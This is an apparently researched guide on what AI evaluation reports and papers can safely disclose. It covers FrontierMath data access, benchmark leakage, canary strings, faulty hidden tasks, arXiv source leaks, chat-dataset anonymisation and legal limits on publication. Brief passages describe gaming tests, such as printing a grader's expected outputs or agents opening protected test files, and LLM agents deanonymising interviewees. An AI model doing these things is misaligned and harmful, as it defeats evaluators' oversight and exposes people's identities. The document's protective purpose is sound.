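FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI made it with OpenAI's money. The main set is called Tiers 1–3, and a harder addition is called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI could see of the first version, apart from the few public problems:

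| | Problems in the private set | Problems OpenAI can read | Solutions OpenAI has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 and disclosed OpenAI's involvement only when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration, while earlier leading models had scored less than 2%. After a contractor complained publicly, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said there was a held-out set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it was still finalising that set, and that OpenAI would receive its 50 problems but not their solutions.

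A developer that has the problems but not the answers can still hire mathematicians to solve them, write practice problems on the same topics, or choose the version of its model that does best on them. Its rivals can't do any of this, so OpenAI's exclusive access is a particular concern when readers compare companies.

The scores on visible and held-out problems don't show that OpenAI gained an advantage. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. On Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the visible ones. Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the held-out problems in that tier, solving 50% of them and 18% of the visible ones. The held-out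 Tier 4 problems may be easier, which would make them a poor control for detecting a leak.

But these results don't rule out an advantage either. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap is wide, from about −4 to +25 points, because only 53 problems had hidden solutions. If the model solves around half the problems, a tester would need about 390 in each group to detect a real ten-point advantage four times out of five. FrontierMath has fewer than that in total. The Canadian institute sensibly recommends using a held-out portion as a control, but a small one can reveal only a very large leak.

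Keeping held-out problems secret also depends on developers' promises about how they will use the data. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so it sent even the held-out Tier 4 problems to OpenAI's servers. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that OpenAI would run a greater legal risk by breaking a written promise about its use of the data than by breaking a vague verbal one. That is a good reason to put such terms in the contract before sharing any tasks. Epoch should also publish the held-out score beside every overall score for an OpenAI model, as it did for GPT-5.4 Pro.

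Epoch AI and ARC Prize disagree about whether models should have web search during tests. ARC Prize doesn't enable it, because a model could put part of a hidden task into a search query. Epoch reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that it tested several models with search on, arguing that the problems aren't online and that mathematicians may look up papers. Search makes the test more realistic for research mathematics, but it also gives the problems another way to leak.

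### Canary strings, encrypted files and gated access

Test makers who publish their tasks can still try to keep them out of training data. One method is to put a canary string, a long random marker, in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. If they don't, the test maker may be able to detect this by giving a model the first half of the string and asking for the rest. When the missing half has 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the chance of guessing it is about one in 18 billion billion.

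A canary string doesn't stop a crawler from collecting the file, so it works only if the developer checks for it. It is also lost when somebody copies a task into a blog post, translates it or takes a screenshot. A model that can complete the string may have seen it only on a page about the benchmark, and a model that can't complete it may still have memorized the tasks. BIG-bench, a large public benchmark, has a canary string in its files, but OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into the model's training data, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. ISED mentions canary strings only as a way to try to detect contamination, and warns that it is generally hard to keep public material out of training data.

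Encrypting the files gives somewhat better protection against accidents. A crawler that collects an encrypted file gets meaningless characters, and a search engine can't match a question to it. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, comes as a password-protected archive with the password printed beside it, so a researcher can open it in a minute but an ordinary crawler can't. An AI agent that can browse the web and run code could open it the same way as the researcher, though, and one person who posts the opened files removes the protection for everybody.

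If the test maker gives the password only to vetted people who accept certain conditions, encryption becomes a form of gated access. NIST researchers found that they could detect cheating more reliably when they had each task's intended solution, so they similarly suggest that test makers release solutions only on request. Any recipient can still leak the material, but the test maker can trace a leaked copy to its source by making small, harmless changes to each copy, such as using different names in a story problem. This helps enforce the conditions, though it can't make a leaked task secret again.

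### Limiting scores and retiring tasks

The simplest way to limit what repeated scores reveal is to report fewer of them. In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed semi-private scores on the live leaderboard and reported the private result once, after entries had closed. Contestants therefore couldn't adjust their programs to the private set. ARC Prize also tells AI companies not to use its tests as a development tool or expect repeated feedback.

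Test makers can also round scores, but the rounding has to be quite coarse. On a 120-task test, a score rounded to the nearest percentage point still reveals, to within one, how many tasks the model solved. Rounding to the nearest five points hides changes of several tasks. This loses some information, but a score of 50% already has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. Coarse rounding is a worse choice when somebody must act on a threshold, for example if a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60%.

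When test makers replace a set of tasks, they can publish the old set so that readers can see what the scores measured. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test about once a year, partly because companies see more of the semi-private tasks with each round of testing. Retired tasks can still help developers practise if the new ones follow the same pattern. Scores on the old and new versions also may not be comparable. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems OpenAI commissioned, even after they stop being useful as a test.

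### What each part of an evaluation report gives away

A reviewer can go through a draft report part by part:

| Part | What it can reveal | Safer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task descriptions | Format and topics that a developer can imitate | The skills the test covers, the number of tasks, how experts wrote and checked them |
| Example items | Complete tasks and answers | Invented examples, or a few real tasks that no longer count towards the score |
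| Prompts | Task text and hints | The full template, with a blank where the task goes |
| Transcripts | Task text, files and correct answers | Full transcripts of public tasks, totals for hidden ones |
| Grading code | Expected answers and weaknesses in the scorer | The scoring program without the answers |
| Per-item results | Which of a model's answers were right | How many tasks were solved by no model, by one, by two and so on |

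FrontierMath is a good example of how to publish sample problems and prompts. It has had 338 problems since a correction in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 12 are public. Epoch publishes its whole prompt with a placeholder for the problem, and readers can look through the models' work on the public problems. These problems show the format, but twelve are too few to judge whether the other 326 are sound, and only two of the twelve come from Tier 4.

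Evaluators should almost always publish their settings, because settings can change a result more than the choice of model does, and publishing them reveals no tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private tasks with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used context-management features designed by the model's provider. A report that gave only one of these scores without the settings would mislead readers badly.

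Transcripts are the hardest part to make safe. Deleting the question isn't enough, because models often restate it as they work, and a final answer marked correct reveals the solution. But readers can also find mistakes in transcripts that they couldn't find in a summary. CAISI, which is part of NIST, discovered by reading other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they had not. NIST recommends publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest secret. The evaluator should choose that subset at random before seeing the results, so that it can't pick flattering examples. It should also check any transcripts it publishes for personal data. If it can't publish any, it can still describe its settings and how it checked for cheating.

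The code that grades answers also needs to be split into published and private parts. For a programming task, the hidden tests contain the values that a correct program should produce, so anyone who has them can write a program that only prints those values. NIST suggests adding checks that the agent doesn't know about. The evaluation report can disclose that these checks exist and how often they changed a result, without publishing the checks themselves.

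Publishing per-item results can give away answers even if the evaluator replaces each task's name with a number. A developer that kept its model's answers may be able to match them to the numbered results and learn which were right. Shuffling the numbers separately for each model prevents this, but it also prevents readers from comparing how different models did on the same task. That comparison helps find faults, since a task that weak models solve and strong models fail may have a wrong answer key. The evaluator can give the full results to an auditor and publish only the totals.

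### Hidden tasks can be wrong

Outsiders can't correct errors in problems they can't see. According to an early account by Epoch AI, mathematicians peer-reviewed every FrontierMath problem, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A month later, after human review, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total.

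Bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the difference between 5% and 42%. If 42% of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would have about a 0.03% chance of including no more than one faulty problem. The second reviewers probably missed errors in problems they had read, or defined errors more narrowly. Epoch also added problems over time, and the later ones may have been worse. Whatever the cause, the early figure gave readers far too much confidence in the test.

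Faulty tasks usually lower scores, whereas leaked tasks raise them. Suppose a share *f* of the problems have the wrong official answer, and a model that solves a share *a* of sound problems never gives those wrong answers. Its score is then *a*(1 − *f*). With *f* at one third, a model that could solve 75% of sound problems scores only 50%. Every model's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. This fits Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts, which reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The old version was therefore a reasonable guide to the models' relative ability at mathematics but a poor guide to their absolute ability.

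Errors in the answer key can also help detect a leak. A model that solves a problem itself should rarely reach the official answer when that answer is wrong, so a model that often does has probably seen the key. Epoch could check this for the faulty problems whose solutions OpenAI had, though a model might also independently make the same natural mistake as the problem's author.

### Outside audit of a hidden test

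An independent expert can check a hidden test without making it public. The expert signs a confidentiality agreement, solves a random sample of tasks before seeing the official answers, and then investigates every disagreement. The test maker publishes the sample size, the number of faults found and what it did about them. If the expert checks 50 tasks and finds no faults, readers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the whole set are faulty, provided the expert is good at finding them. FrontierMath's early reviews show how much this estimate depends on the expert's ability to find faults.

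The test maker can also publish a hash of the whole test set, as Anthropic does for unpublished vulnerabilities. When the test maker retires and releases the set, readers can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed.

An auditor needs access to the tasks as well as expertise. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods, scoring and security, but not every result. This oversight of the rules is useful, but it may not catch a faulty task. Epoch would need OpenAI's written permission to show an outside auditor the problems that OpenAI owns, which gives a developer under test some control over who checks the test. Test makers should refuse such terms, or at least secure the right to appoint an auditor before they accept a developer's money. ISED suggests that impartial bodies such as the Network's institutes could keep held-out sets and run the tests themselves. These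 bodies would have the access an auditor needs, but someone else should still check their answers.

Epoch's review showed that AI systems can make audits cheaper, but the company that runs the model then sees the tasks. The auditor therefore needs the same data retention agreement with that company as it would need to run the test on the company's model.

When the rules are public, readers can do some checking themselves and ask about discrepancies. For example, ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but the organization reports costs of $26,000 and $19,000 for GPT-6 Astra's two results. It may have waived or changed the cap, and the discrepancy doesn't make the scores wrong.

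A test maker that can't arrange an audit has less reason to keep its tasks secret. The 15% leak in the earlier example raised a score from 40% to 49%, but an answer key that was wrong on a third of the tasks would lower the original 40% to about 27%. If outsiders would find those errors once the tasks were published, keeping the tasks secret could make the score less accurate than the leak would.

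## What personal data and secrets can leave with a paper?

Authors can cut every dangerous detail and hidden test task from a paper and still publish them by accident. Some preprint servers, including arXiv, the most widely used, release a paper's source files along with the PDF. Most of these files are in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which a percent sign keeps the rest of a line out of the PDF but leaves it in the source. The problem drew wide attention in 2023, when readers found deleted passages about toxic output in the source of a paper on GPT-4.

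In *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University examined all 2.7 million arXiv submissions with source files, from the site's launch in 1991 to the end of 2025. They looked for files the paper didn't need, metadata (information stored in a file about its origin, such as who made it and where), and comments and other text that never appear in the PDF. Because thousands of authors share the same templates, the team counted only material that occurred in at most two submissions. By that count, 88% of submissions contained something unneeded.

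The 88% is a measure of untidiness more than of harm, since much of the material is old formatting or discarded drafts. The team had a language model flag sensitive comments, compared its judgements with 500 comments labelled by hand, and estimated that at least 3.6% of comments were sensitive. Those include blunt opinions about reviewers as well as personal data. The more serious findings are rarer:

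| Hidden material | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Google Docs links that let anyone view the document | 1,119 links |
| Google Docs links that let anyone edit the document | 699 links |
| Access to survey data about study participants | 18 cases |
| API tokens, which let a program use an online account | 265 in 128 submissions |
| Passwords | 171 in 82 submissions |
| Private encryption keys | 4 in 4 submissions |
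| GPS positions | 7,326 submissions |
| Complete editing histories of a project | 74 submissions |

The password count is doubtful. In the text, Pennekamp and colleagues report all 171 as confirmed by hand, but in their table of search results they estimate that only 52 to 73 were genuine. For ethical reasons, they didn't try any of the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked. Even one working credential can be enough for an attack, though, and an agent found working credentials online the day before the Hugging Face attack.

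Computer science papers contained more hidden material than papers in other fields, and security papers contained more than the rest of computer science. Of 1,974 papers the team matched to security conferences, only 70 contained none. The team suggests that security researchers have more elaborate source files, not that they are more careless. It also describes the differences between fields as minor, and with millions of papers even a small difference is statistically significant.

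*You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a separate study of 100,000 submissions, found nearly 650 links that opened private files on cloud storage services and a web address containing the login details for a private chat. There is less evidence that anyone exploits such leaks. The Aachen team planted traps in one of its own papers in May 2025, and nobody had opened the links that appeared only in the source files. However, one paper is a small test, and a thief could copy the source files without opening the links.

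The team warned 2,660 authors of 1,141 papers. Only 41% of the 112 who completed its survey had known that their source files were public and what that implied. Seven uploaded a clean version without realising that the old one stays available. Help Net Security concluded that authors must cancel an exposed credential or close access to the document, because cleaning the file afterwards doesn't help.

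### How well do cleaning tools work?

Several free programs are meant to clean LaTeX files before upload. Pennekamp and colleagues tried six on a set of short test cases, and none handled them all. They then ran the tools on the 2.32 million papers they could still compile. The best-known tool, Google's arxiv_latex_cleaner, would have removed something from 91% of them, but on 19% it crashed, stopped the paper from compiling or changed how the pages looked. Some of the cleaned files still contained links to shared drafts, and none of the six tools removed metadata.

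The team's own tool, ALC-NG, analyses the structure of the LaTeX code instead of searching for patterns, and also removes metadata. It removed something from 98% of the papers and broke 15%. It is probably the best choice at present, although its makers also designed the tests. The Aachen research group itself warns in COMSYS's *Presentation at IEEE S&P and More* (2026) that such tools are far from perfect, and recommends checking their output. Broken papers are also a risk, because an author whose cleaned files won't compile may upload the originals.

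### User conversations released as datasets

AI researchers also publish personal data on purpose, usually believing that they have made it anonymous. *WildChat* (2024) released over a million ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to the collection in return for free access. Its makers removed personal details, gave locations no more precisely than the state, and had lawyers review each release. According to *WildFeedback* (2024), they used Presidio, Microsoft's software for finding personal information, and their own rules for details such as telephone numbers and web addresses.

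The WildChat researchers also replaced each user's IP address with a hash, and they claim that these measures make it infeasible to trace a conversation to a person. That claim is too strong. As *WildFeedback* points out, matching hashes and browser details could link several conversations from the same user, and a reader could then combine what the user revealed in each. Hashing alone is also weak protection for an IP address, because the older standard, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a computer to try them all.

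*Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, and its researchers told the dataset's maintainers before publishing. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to check 1.24 million messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and found personal information in 34.5% of them. Users seldom stated their age or gender and more often revealed it through context. Personal information also kept appearing throughout their histories, so a reviewer can't judge a dataset by the first message of each chat.

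### Why deleting names is not enough

Suppose the invented chat user from the list of five checks lives in a village of 2,000 adults, 3% of whom work for her employer, and has an illness that affects one person in 2,000.

1. The village narrows the search to 2,000 people.
2. The employer narrows it to 60.
3. Each of her 59 colleagues from the village has a 1 in 2,000 chance of having the illness too. The chance that none of them does is 0.9995⁵⁹, or about 97%.

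She is therefore almost certainly the only person who fits the description, assuming the illness has nothing to do with the job. A stranger still needs a way to link it to a name, such as a fundraising page, but a colleague may recognise her at once. If the publisher replaces the village with a region of a million adults and the employer with an industry that employs 2% of them, about 20,000 people match the region and industry, and about ten of them have the illness. That protects her much better than deleting her name did, but the protection may fail if somebody also learns her age.

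Trying to identify someone from redacted text used to take a skilled investigator hours. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned a publication and used language models with web search to look for each publication. She found six of them. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

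Li told Anthropic the day after the release and asked it to take the dataset down, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent is a good answer for participants who understood the risk, but the script for the general workforce interviews promised that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, which could easily have led them to think there was no risk. Some scientists also criticised colleagues, who hadn't consented.

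Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, later judged that their system had identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same dataset, though they couldn't confirm the matches with certainty. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches (3.4%), also without a list of true identities.

To get a firmer test, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The five most accurate of 15 model configurations each named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Wen and Li then tried different kinds of masking on 143 interviews that at least one configuration had already solved:

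| Treatment of the text | Average share identified |
| --- | --- |
| Original interview | 75.1% |
| Names masked with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Passages that a trained model considered identifying removed | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking names hardly helped because a role, a project and a period of time are often enough to identify somebody. Even after masking, the most successful model, Kimi K3, identified 85.3% of these people. Everyone in the test had a public profile, and Wen and Li had chosen interviews that models could solve, so this figure isn't an estimate for the general public. The 3.4% is a better guide to ordinary interviews, but it is likely to rise as models improve and participants publish more.

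Removing whole passages cut the average much further, but also removed 2.64% of the text. Using false details worked slightly better, but it makes the data less truthful, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Neither method is good enough for a dataset about people who would be harmed if identified.

### Personal text that a model reproduces

Papers about models that repeat their training data often print examples. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to produce a real person's name, email address, telephone number and postal address. They blacked out these details in the printed example because all of them were accurate.

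Blacking out personal details may not be enough if the surrounding text is searchable. If researchers hide a telephone number but print the rest of the line exactly, a reader may find the number by searching for that line. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) used a similar method. It studied commercial models whose training data is secret, so its researchers checked whether personal details in the models' output also appeared in public code on GitHub.

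It is usually safer to report what kind of detail the model revealed and how often, and to show its form with an invented example. Authors should also mask details they can't trace to a source, because a phone number the model made up may still belong to somebody.

### Agent transcripts

An AI agent's transcript includes the files it opened and the results of its commands as well as the conversation, so it can expose people who never spoke to the agent. It can also reveal test tasks. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) published almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that programmers had chosen to log publicly. The researchers masked names with Presidio and removed credentials with TruffleHog, a program that scans for secrets. These steps are a sensible minimum, but judging by Wen and Li's evidence, they won't hide a programmer whose project is recognisable.

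Authors may also publish transcripts without meaning to. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) collected 14,789 sessions from 1,441 public code repositories, where a logging tool had saved them in a hidden folder. Some programmers may have wanted to share their sessions, but a research team should check for such folders before releasing its code. Online demonstrations can also leak what users type. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 9,372 AI applications on public hosting sites whose logs recorded users' input, including 62 that recorded personal medical data.

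The most reliable protection is not to release the real material. *SWE-Clar* (2026) based a programming benchmark on work commissioned by real clients, but released it with synthetic records and left out the clients' conversations and identities. It also checked the code, file paths and media metadata for anything missed. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) used software to delete passwords, user names and email addresses, then let participants read exactly what they would upload. The researchers promised never to release the chats as a dataset, and to remove names and file paths from any excerpt they published.

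Companies' secrets need the same care as personal ones. METR (2026) treats transcripts from public models as less sensitive than those from unreleased models or those that include a model's hidden reasoning. It gives its strictest protection to business information such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents, which an agent working inside a company might find and quote.

Authors who ask a chatbot to anonymise a transcript should read the result closely, because it may mention what was removed. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) collected replies with this problem. One ended with a note that the username and password had been removed. Another was a letter of recommendation with a line informing the recipient that it no longer mentioned the candidate's personal achievements.

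### EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) applies to research teams based in the EU, wherever their participants live. Article 4 defines personal data as any information about a person whom someone can identify, directly or indirectly. Under recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. When an attempt to identify someone costs less than a dollar, a detailed interview without names will often still be personal data.

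Authors who release such data need a legal basis, such as consent, and must meet a further condition for sensitive information such as health or political opinions. Article 89 allows exemptions from some duties for research, but only with safeguards. These include limiting the data to what the researchers need, and using data that no longer identifies anyone if it would serve their purpose. The European Commission proposed changes to the definition of personal data in November 2025, so authors should check the text in force.

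### A practical order for the check

Software can do much of the work in the first four steps below. The last three need a person's judgement. Authors who plan to release a dataset should allow weeks for the seventh step.

1. Source files: copy only the files the paper needs into an empty folder, run a cleaning tool, and compare the new PDF with the old one. Then search the files for any comments that remain.
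2. Metadata: strip it from photographs, figures and PDFs, and look for user names in file paths.
3. Links: open each one in a browser that isn't logged in to any account.
4. Credentials: scan the paper's files, the code and the code's editing history. Cancel any credential that has already left the team's own machines.
5. Transcripts: look for hidden folders of saved chats, and read the results of the agent's commands as well as its messages.
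6. Examples: search the web for a distinctive phrase from each one, and rewrite any example that leads to a person.
7. Dataset: ask somebody outside the team to try to identify a sample of the people in it, using a language model with web search. Participants may not have agreed to let an AI company see their data, so the model should run on the team's own machines, and its searches shouldn't quote the text. If the tester succeeds, make the identifying details vaguer and test again, or don't release the dataset publicly.

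## When does national security limit what may be published?

An AI researcher in the United States who has never held a security clearance, taken defence funding or applied for a patent can legally publish almost any finding about AI, so withholding one for national security reasons is nearly always voluntary. Legal limits depend less on how dangerous a finding is than on who the author is and where the information came from, so a reviewer has to ask about both.

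### US laws that can stop a publication

People with security clearances have the heaviest duties. They sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information, and those who handle the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit related writing for review before showing it to outsiders. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In court, the government didn't claim that the book contained classified information, but Snepp still had to give up his earnings from it. An AI engineer who gets a clearance to help with a classified evaluation may have to submit a paper she writes years later for review.

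Officials can't stop outsiders from publishing in the same way. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, they can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's discovery about its own model doesn't become classified just because it worries an intelligence agency. But an agency that pays for research can gain control through the contract. Under a standard clause in US defence contracts, the contractor needs approval before releasing even unclassified information about the work, unless both sides have agreed that the work is fundamental research.

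On the US government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a secret document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". No similar law covers AI, but an evaluator who tests a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear weapons might hold secret data without any leak if the chatbot works out correct design information.

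Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year but can be renewed, and an inventor who breaks it risks two years in prison. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. The office lifted it about two months later, after a public outcry. If a company files a patent application before submitting a paper, an order could block both.

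US export controls cover technical information as well as goods. Emailing controlled technology to a colleague in Paris is an export, and so is explaining it to a visiting foreign colleague in Boston. The regulations exempt published information and fundamental research. Research is fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results widely, and if the researchers have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on it. A university team can lose the exemption by giving a sponsor the right to veto its paper.

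Posting attack code for everyone can be legally simpler than giving it only to vetted researchers, because only the public release counts as publication. A team that restricts access may need an export licence to share the code with researchers abroad. Most AI software needs no licence for most countries, but a team that plans gated access should check whether its code does.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Can it stop an AI paper? |
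| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearance agreements | People who have had access to classified information | Yes, if the paper draws on that information |
| Atomic Energy Act | Everyone | Only if the paper contains data on nuclear weapons or materials |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applicants who receive an order | Yes, for that invention |
| Export controls | Anyone who shares controlled technology with foreigners | Rarely, because openly published research is exempt |

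### The hydrogen bomb article

The US government used the Atomic Energy Act against *The Progressive*, a political magazine, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced together his account from public sources and interviews. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy stifled public debate.

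Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March 1979. He accepted that it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but feared it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He also reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would damage free speech, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

The magazine appealed, and other people began looking for the same information. On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons. The letter contained much of what Morland had written. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine ran the article in November.

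The order had lasted almost six months, but it bound only the magazine, not Hansen. By going to court, the government had also revealed that Morland was close enough to the truth that it wanted to stop him. An agency that sued to block publication of a particular attack on an AI system would likewise confirm that the attack works, and anyone who found it independently could post it immediately.

The case is a poor guide to what a court would decide about an AI paper. Warren relied on a law written for nuclear weapons, and no appeal court ruled on whether his order was constitutional. The case's collapse also doesn't prove that keeping technical secrets is pointless. There is more reason to keep a working attack in an AI paper secret than there was to keep Morland's article secret. A reader may need only a laptop to use the attack, while a country that reads the article still needs plutonium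 or enriched uranium and an industry to turn it into a bomb.

### The H5N1 papers

The bird-flu dispute of 2011–2012 tested voluntary restraint. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had altered H5N1 influenza so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

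The board had no power to enforce this, but the journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to send the full versions to scientists who needed them. Officials never found a workable way to do so, partly because of export controls and freedom-of-information law.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised texts made clearer that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and members heard that the details could help people who monitor flu in the wild. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

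Reviewers of AI research can learn from this that redaction is difficult to sustain unless someone has arranged how defenders will get the missing part. A short delay can also be useful, even if the full paper is eventually published, because the first estimate of the danger may be wrong. Here, the board changed its estimate within about three months.

The comparison between biology and AI is weaker on enforcement. The US government had funded both teams, and two journals controlled when the papers came out. An AI company can fund its own research and post it without a journal. Even in biology the review came late, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

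### Export licences in the EU

The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 for procedural reasons, without settling whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

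Regulation (EU) 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use technology from the EU. It covers technology on a common list but exempts information already in the public domain and basic scientific research. It defines basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. The American research exemption depends largely on whether the researchers are free to publish, while the European one depends on how practical the work is. A team that builds an attack to test a commercial product may therefore qualify for the American exemption but not the European one.

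Most AI research isn't on the EU list. The most likely exceptions are papers about AI systems that break into computers, because the list includes technology for developing "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a computer's protections. The list exempts disclosing vulnerabilities to the people who fix them or coordinate the fixes, but that exemption doesn't clearly cover publishing a whole attack system. European researchers should ask their national export authority before submitting such a paper.

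### Where US policy on dual-use biology stands

After the H5N1 dispute, the US government wrote a series of policies on dual-use research in the life sciences, including one in May 2024. A year later, in Executive Order 14292, President Trump told officials to revise or replace that policy within 120 days. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, more than 14 months after the order. It replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight set up in 2012, 2014 and 2017.

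Under the new policy, federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work on biological agents that could seriously harm society and that is intended to produce, does produce or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment. The H5N1 experiments would probably meet this definition. If a project only might lead to one of these outcomes, an independent board must review it, normally within 90 days, before an agency can fund it.

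The US Government is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider setting up reviews for risky work, and authors need to describe their precautions only if a journal asks. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), adds that the policy isn't intended to impede publishing. But a funder can make a grant conditional on limits to sharing information, and the policy's definition of serious harm can include an information hazard. A biologist may therefore be bound by her grant rather than by any general law on publishing.

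The policy barely covers AI models for biology. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies when scientists propose to make or modify an agent in the laboratory based on such a design, if the work fits the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research. A team with a federal grant can therefore build a model that designs proteins and publish it without breaking the ban.

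The Center for Health Security (2025) wanted Congress to extend dual-use rules to computational research and private companies. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that computational studies might fall within the categories of the 2024 policy. The 2026 policy appears narrower in its coverage of computational research than the 2024 policy it replaced.

Controlling the laboratory first is reasonable, but a physical check is a weak reason for having no check on the AI model at all. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains, somebody has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. In November 2026 the White House accordingly required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check customers and orders.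 But the Congressional Research Service also cites a warning from NIST that current screening tools might miss dangerous sequences designed by AI. If screening fails, nobody can recall a model that has already been published.

The policy was also slow to take effect. In July 2026, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, issued a notice titled *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. One part of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue their guidance and another gives them 120, and NIH uses the shorter period.

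### The unpublished White House framework

For AI's cyber risks, the US government chose a voluntary arrangement and kept its terms secret. President Trump set it up in Executive Order 14409, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order, signed on 2 June, has three main parts:

- Officials develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations.
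- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

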